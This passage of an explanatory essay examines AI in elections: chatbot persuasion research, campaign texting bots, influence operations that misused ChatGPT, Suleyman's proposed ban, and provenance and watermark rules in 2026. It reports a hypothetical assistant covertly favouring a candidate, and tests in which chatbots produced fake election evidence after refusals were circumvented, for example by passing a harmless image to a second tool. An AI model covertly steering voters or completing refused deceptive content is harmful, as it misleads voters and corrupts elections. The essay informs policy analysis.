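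Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. But the covert bot could try to persuade users only when the conversation allowed it, so its small effect may reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. It might have more opportunities to persuade on a subject that comes up every day.

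Political campaigns have tried to start chatbot conversations with voters by text message. Deseret News (2026) describes how the firm Convos trains a chatbot on a candidate's website and past remarks, then sends mass texts hoping that voters will reply. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that other companies' bots imitate the candidate and record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found that a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with such bots, some of them to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

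Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's figure that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, who did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-made ads, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This polling gap is weak evidence about chatbots, because polls miss for many reasons and ads can't hold a conversation.

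Covert operators have found other uses for AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russians ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), local employees did much of its research, apparently unaware of who they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to a superior.

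Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its impact scale, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted. That rating is hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's description of such efforts as hilariously ineffective, which relies on OpenAI's first report, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale. The Iranians also got their invented reporters into real outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

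Both operations gained an audience by deceiving people who already had one, and neither depended on a chatbot persuading voters individually. OpenAI can observe only its own service, though, so an operator running a persuasive model on their own computer would not appear in its reports. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a model small enough to run on a laptop and raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, mainly by having a second model pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

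### From opinions to votes

A rough calculation shows how much these findings could matter in a close election. In 2020, about 44,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin together separated Joe Biden from Donald Trump, out of some 11.7 million cast. Suppose a campaign has a chatbot text every voter on the other side, or about 5.85 million people. The number who switch is then:

opposing voters × share who converse × share of those who switch × share of the effect left on polling day

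Suppose 1.7 percent of people converse, as in the campaign Tadepalli cites, and 3.9 percent of those switch candidates. The second figure is generous because it treats the points of preference reported by Lin and colleagues as votes. If a third of the effect lasts, about 1,300 people change sides. Each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 2,600 votes, or 6 percent of what was needed. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

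| Case | Share who converse | Share who switch | Effect left | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.7% | 3.9% | One third | 2,600 |
| Conversations on the eve of the vote | 1.7% | 3.9% | All | 7,800 |
| Effect as large as in Canada and Poland | 1.7% | 10% | One third | 6,600 |
| Larger effect, on the eve of the vote | 1.7% | 10% | All | 19,900 |
| Many more voters converse | 29% | 3.9% | One third | 44,100 |

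The share of voters who talk with the chatbot matters most because it has the most room to grow. Perfect timing could at most triple the result, and the larger effect found abroad would multiply it by about two and a half, but getting everyone to talk would multiply it by nearly sixty. Even the starting case overstates the chatbot's effect, because it treats a reply to a text as a six-minute discussion and ignores the texts the other side can send. Still, 2,600 votes would be enough to decide a much closer race.

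Popular AI assistants already have the reach that campaign texts lack. If half of the opposing voters used an assistant that covertly favoured a candidate, and it moved 1 percent of those users, the margin would change by 58,500 votes. The 1 percent figure comes from Velez and colleagues' result on a single economic policy, and people may hold more firmly to a presidential candidate than to a view on one policy. An effect that small is also hard to tell from zero in a sample of 3,160. Still, the company that controls the assistant would be better placed to sway voters this way than any outside propagandist. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly warn that suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

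## His remedies: no AI in campaigning, and marks that show where content came from

In his 2023 Fortune article, Suleyman demanded "explicitly and promptly banning the use of AI and chatbots in electioneering", starting with the 2024 elections, and added, "No ifs or buts." Such a ban is one answer to the risk that the supplier of a popular assistant could tilt an election. He wanted it made law, and he thought it was a good place for legislators to begin because most calls to regulate AI lacked specifics.

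His own demand is less specific than he suggested. Elsewhere in the article, Suleyman asks for a ban on "the use of AI in elections", which covers far more than electioneering. It would also stop an election office from using AI to find false posts about polling stations, though that isn't an attempt to win votes for anyone. The narrower wording fits better with what he said a month later. Herrick (2023), in *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, reports three rules he was then proposing: no electioneering, no "digital counterfeit people", and limits on AI that improves itself, which have little to do with elections. The slur video he had imagined and the New Hampshire calls would each break the first two rules.

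Inflection adopted a version of the first rule itself. On 17 October 2023, Suleyman told a conference that the company would not let Pi advocate for any political candidate. A company can adopt such a rule quickly, but it covers only that company's own product. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aims to Limit Chatbot Use in Voting and Elections* (2023) adds that Inflection was talking to other startups about similar limits before the American vote.

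### Hard cases for a ban

Suppose a candidate records a speech in English and uses software to turn it into Tamil, in her own voice and with matching lip movements. Suleyman's article lists a politician speaking several Indian dialects among the first real examples of what worried him, so he apparently meant the ban to cover this. Yet voters hear what the candidate wanted to tell them, and may be misled only about which languages she speaks. Without the software, a campaign that couldn't afford interpreters and voice actors might not address Tamil speakers at all.

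A leaflet that a volunteer drafts with a chatbot and then rewrites is even harder to regulate, because nobody can tell from the finished text that AI was used. Word processors now have AI built in, so a strict ban would also have to define when correcting a sentence becomes writing one. EU law instead exempts publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest from disclosing its origin if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code commit to having such review in place, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A campaign that checks and signs its leaflet should have little trouble qualifying for the exemption.

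Satire is often meant to turn voters against a politician, so a ban on AI electioneering would cover it, even though its audience usually knows it is fake. Politicians also make it harder to separate satire from electioneering. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law against deceptive election content in 2024 and later posted AI-made political videos. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* judged the videos to be at odds with the spirit of that law.

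The case that affects most people is a voter asking a chatbot about a candidate. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and describes people asking them how to register and who is on the ballot. Pi's rule would let a chatbot give a plain answer but not recommend a candidate. But if a voter lists the three issues she cares about and asks which candidate fits them, any useful reply amounts to a recommendation.

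Chatbots also get facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained a factual error. In tests for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time. These findings are compatible, since a chatbot can reject a conspiracy theory and still give the wrong registration deadline. For practical questions like this, referring voters to the election office seems a better rule than giving no answer.

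### Free speech and enforcement

In the United States, the constitutional protection of political speech would be an obstacle to a ban. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws from 2024 on election deepfakes, after a challenge by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. One law required large platforms to remove deceptive material, and the judge found that it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability. The other restricted people from distributing such material, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment. A ban that also covered honest uses of AI, such as drafting a leaflet, would restrict even more speech and is therefore unlikely to survive.

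Suleyman's best reply is that regulators can restrict a method of campaigning without judging the message. PolitiFact recounts that after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, regardless of what they say. He can also rely on company policy, because the First Amendment limits governments and leaves private suppliers free to refuse political work. The drawback of relying on companies is that a few of them decide which political uses of a general tool are acceptable.

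Enforcement is a bigger problem. A foreign intelligence service will not obey an electoral law, and a forger can use an openly released model that no company controls. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that users can remove the safeguards on such tools more easily. A ban might therefore give dishonest campaigns an advantage over honest ones. Still, registered campaigns buy services from vendors and keep accounts, so investigators could find a firm that runs a candidate's chatbot without having to detect AI-written text. A ban would work better against the organised, paid persuasion that Suleyman feared than against anonymous fakes.

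The ban would also catch uses most people would welcome. In PoliticsHome's *AI has given me back my voice* (2026), a British parliamentarian describes regaining the ability to speak through AI. Banning that person from campaigning with the same voice would be hard to defend. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written articles and chatbot conversations meant to prepare people for false rumours before they hear them. The broader wording in Fortune would make this work illegal, even though it is not electioneering.

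*Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* proposes a narrower ban on using AI to impersonate real people or organisations. With an exception for people who consent to being imitated, the ban would allow the translated speech and the restored voice but still prohibit the slur video. It would not cover a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI and argues for a candidate, so addressing Suleyman's warning about persuasion would require a second rule.

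### What legislators did instead

No major democracy has adopted the ban he asked for. In the US, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections around the 2024 vote, many of them requiring labels on synthetic media. Meanwhile, campaigns are using AI chatbots to talk to voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Human canvassers can make the same mistakes, but a chatbot can repeat one to thousands of people in an afternoon.

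British ministers have refused even a narrow ban on AI-made fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. Members of the House of Lords called for one on 30 November 2026, during a debate on the Representation of the People Bill. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports the government's answer that there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, had raised the case of George Freeman, a Conservative MP. In October 2025, a fake video showed him defecting to Reform UK. The police told Freeman that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. A politician in that position can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and often means suing an anonymous account.

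The government's reason is a good argument against requiring software to delete every suspected deepfake, but a weaker one against creating a criminal offence, because a court does not depend on software alone. Freeman could testify that he never defected, and police could search a suspect's computer for the original files.

### What his companies signed

Neither Suleyman's article nor his three rules mention provenance data or watermarks. He is linked to them mainly through commitments made by companies he led. On 21 July 2023, six weeks before the article came out, Inflection joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies promised to develop ways for people to tell when audio or visual content came from AI, using provenance data, watermarks or both. The promise did not cover text or the default voices of AI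 assistants. Inflection's own product, Pi, wrote text and spoke in such voices, so the commitment barely applied to it.

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Inflection and Microsoft were among twenty companies that signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. It covered convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. The signatories promised to work on provenance, watermarking and detection and to respond to deceptive content, but not to ban or remove it. AI-written text was again outside the scope, so the accord did not cover the persuasive chatbots that Suleyman had wanted to keep out of politics.

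AlgorithmWatch found in an experiment that the companies' efforts fell far short of what was needed (*Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*) that the accord's website seems to have disappeared and that no one has recently reported on the signatories' progress.

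Microsoft was already working on provenance when Suleyman arrived in March 2024, and he inherited its policies. In 2021 it had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main technical standard for signed records of where content came from. By early 2024 Microsoft had announced that it would attach such records to images from its AI tools, and it ran a website where candidates could report deepfakes. These records do not prevent anyone from making a deceptive image. *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested Microsoft's Image Creator and three other tools in early 2024 and obtained election disinformation in 41 percent of cases.

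### How signed records and watermarks work

Provenance data under the C2PA standard works like a tamper-evident seal:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made the file, including whether it used AI.
2. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the content, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
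3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate attached to the file links that key to a company.
4. A compatible editor that later changes the file adds a new signed record, which refers back to the old one.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the certificate.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the scene is real. Someone could photograph a screen showing a deepfake, and the camera would correctly sign the result as a photograph. In Local News Matters' *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, Eddan Katz of Encypher, which makes provenance tools, explained that the software verifies that a record exists, whereas ordinary detection tries to guess whether the content looks artificial.

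A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In a simple textbook version, the generator uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 at random to each pixel of an image, then makes the +1 pixels very slightly brighter and the −1 pixels very slightly darker. To check an image, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness (measured from the image's average) by its secret number and averages the results. The average is about zero for an unmarked image, because the positive and negative values cancel out, and slightly above zero for a marked one.

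This works because images contain so many pixels. Suppose brightness typically varies by 50 units and the generator shifts each pixel by 1 unit, far too little to see. Across a million pixels, chance variation in the average is about 50 divided by the square root of 1,000,000, or 0.05 units. The watermark's 1-unit shift is twenty times that. Google's SynthID uses trained neural networks to place and read a more robust mark, but it also relies on a weak signal spread across the whole image.

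Developers can mark text by having the model slightly favour words from a secret half of its vocabulary. An unmarked passage of 200 words would contain about 100 words from that half, give or take seven, so a count of 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark. At the same rate, a marked campaign text of 20 words would contain 14, but an unmarked one would contain at least that many about one time in seventeen. The opening messages of campaigns' chatbot conversations are therefore too short to mark reliably.

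### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Weatherbed explains in *OpenAI says it's getting serious about AI detection and labeling* that people can easily remove signed records, and that some platforms strip them by accident when a user uploads a file. Taking a screenshot also creates a new file without the record. Watermarks usually survive a screenshot, which is why OpenAI now puts SynthID marks in its images as well as signed records. But heavy editing, or playing a recording through a speaker and capturing it on another phone, can weaken a watermark until the detector misses it. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark in text in the same way.

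A forger can also choose a generator that adds no mark, or run an open model and switch the marking off. Marking requires platforms to cooperate too. Anne Neuberger, then a White House official, said in an IBM article that there would always be some "not interested in being responsible".

A missing mark is weak evidence that a clip is real when forgers are determined. Suppose 10 of every 100 suspicious clips are fake, and forgers avoid or remove the mark on nine of those 10. Of the 99 clips without a mark, nine are fake, or about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent before anyone checked. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

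Marking real images as AI-made also does harm. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labelled their real photographs as made with AI after they used AI tools for minor edits. Someone could deliberately get an AI mark added to a genuine but damaging photograph of a politician by using a generator to make a trivial change. The politician could then cite the mark as evidence of forgery, which would be a stronger form of the liar's dividend than a bare denial.

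California Assembly staff describe a three-step state plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. Signing genuine recordings would help a campaign authenticate its own videos, but it helps less with recordings that politicians didn't want made. If a waiter films a candidate at a private dinner on an old phone, the video will have no signature, and voters may distrust it if they have learned to distrust unsigned footage. Voters can hardly rely on their own judgement either. In the CSIS study of nearly 1,300 people, participants correctly told synthetic media from real media 51.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

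### Marking and detection in 2026

Legislators have made marking compulsory in two large markets. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made content so that software can detect it, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. According to the European Commission, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), which adds that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that deepfake disclosure had no such grace period, and that satire, fiction and art face a lighter duty. Content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt.

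California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. Under the California Legislature's *AB 853*, providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio from their own systems. Large platforms must start looking for provenance data in January 2027, and rules for cameras follow in 2028, so neither requirement was in force for the 2026 midterms.

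Early compliance was poor. In August, journalists and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

In the Brennan Center's tests, researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok complied. The researchers then fed the prompts to AI tools, and every tool produced deceptive material, some of it very convincing. One version of ChatGPT would produce a fake government memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. The chatbots did better with text, rejecting every conspiracy theory the researchers put to them, though Norden said that one response in three contained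 a factual error.

Chatbots were still bad at recognising AI-made images despite California's law. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most did not check for the labels the law requires. The law does not require companies to make their marks readable by one another's tools. Norden identified Gemini as the only chatbot that had begun to read the embedded data, and it told users that the data were only one piece of evidence.

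By October, some safeguards had weakened. Ahmed reports that Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and that Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved, answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company among the six image generators they retested. Even that progress may not extend to images of politicians. In *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of tests.

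Refusals were sometimes easy to get around. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the video and image tool Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters. The researchers gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. A single company's election rule, like the one Inflection had for Pi, can do little on its own if another company's tool can finish what the first company's tool refused.

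The UK Electoral Commission's planned three-hour alerts do not depend on marks. An AI system would scan social media and pass suspicious posts to staff, who would decide which candidates to warn. Ball reports that in a pilot in May 2026, the software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, ten of which staff judged misleading enough to refer to platforms or the police. The small number of flagged posts matters because a filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine posts would have given staff about 30,000 to read. The pilot figures don't include how many fakes the software missed. Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, does not expect to catch the makers of fakes in time, because finding them usually takes weeks or months.

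An early warning would do little against the fake slur video in Suleyman's scenario, because the campaign already knows about it and voters do not believe the campaign's denial.
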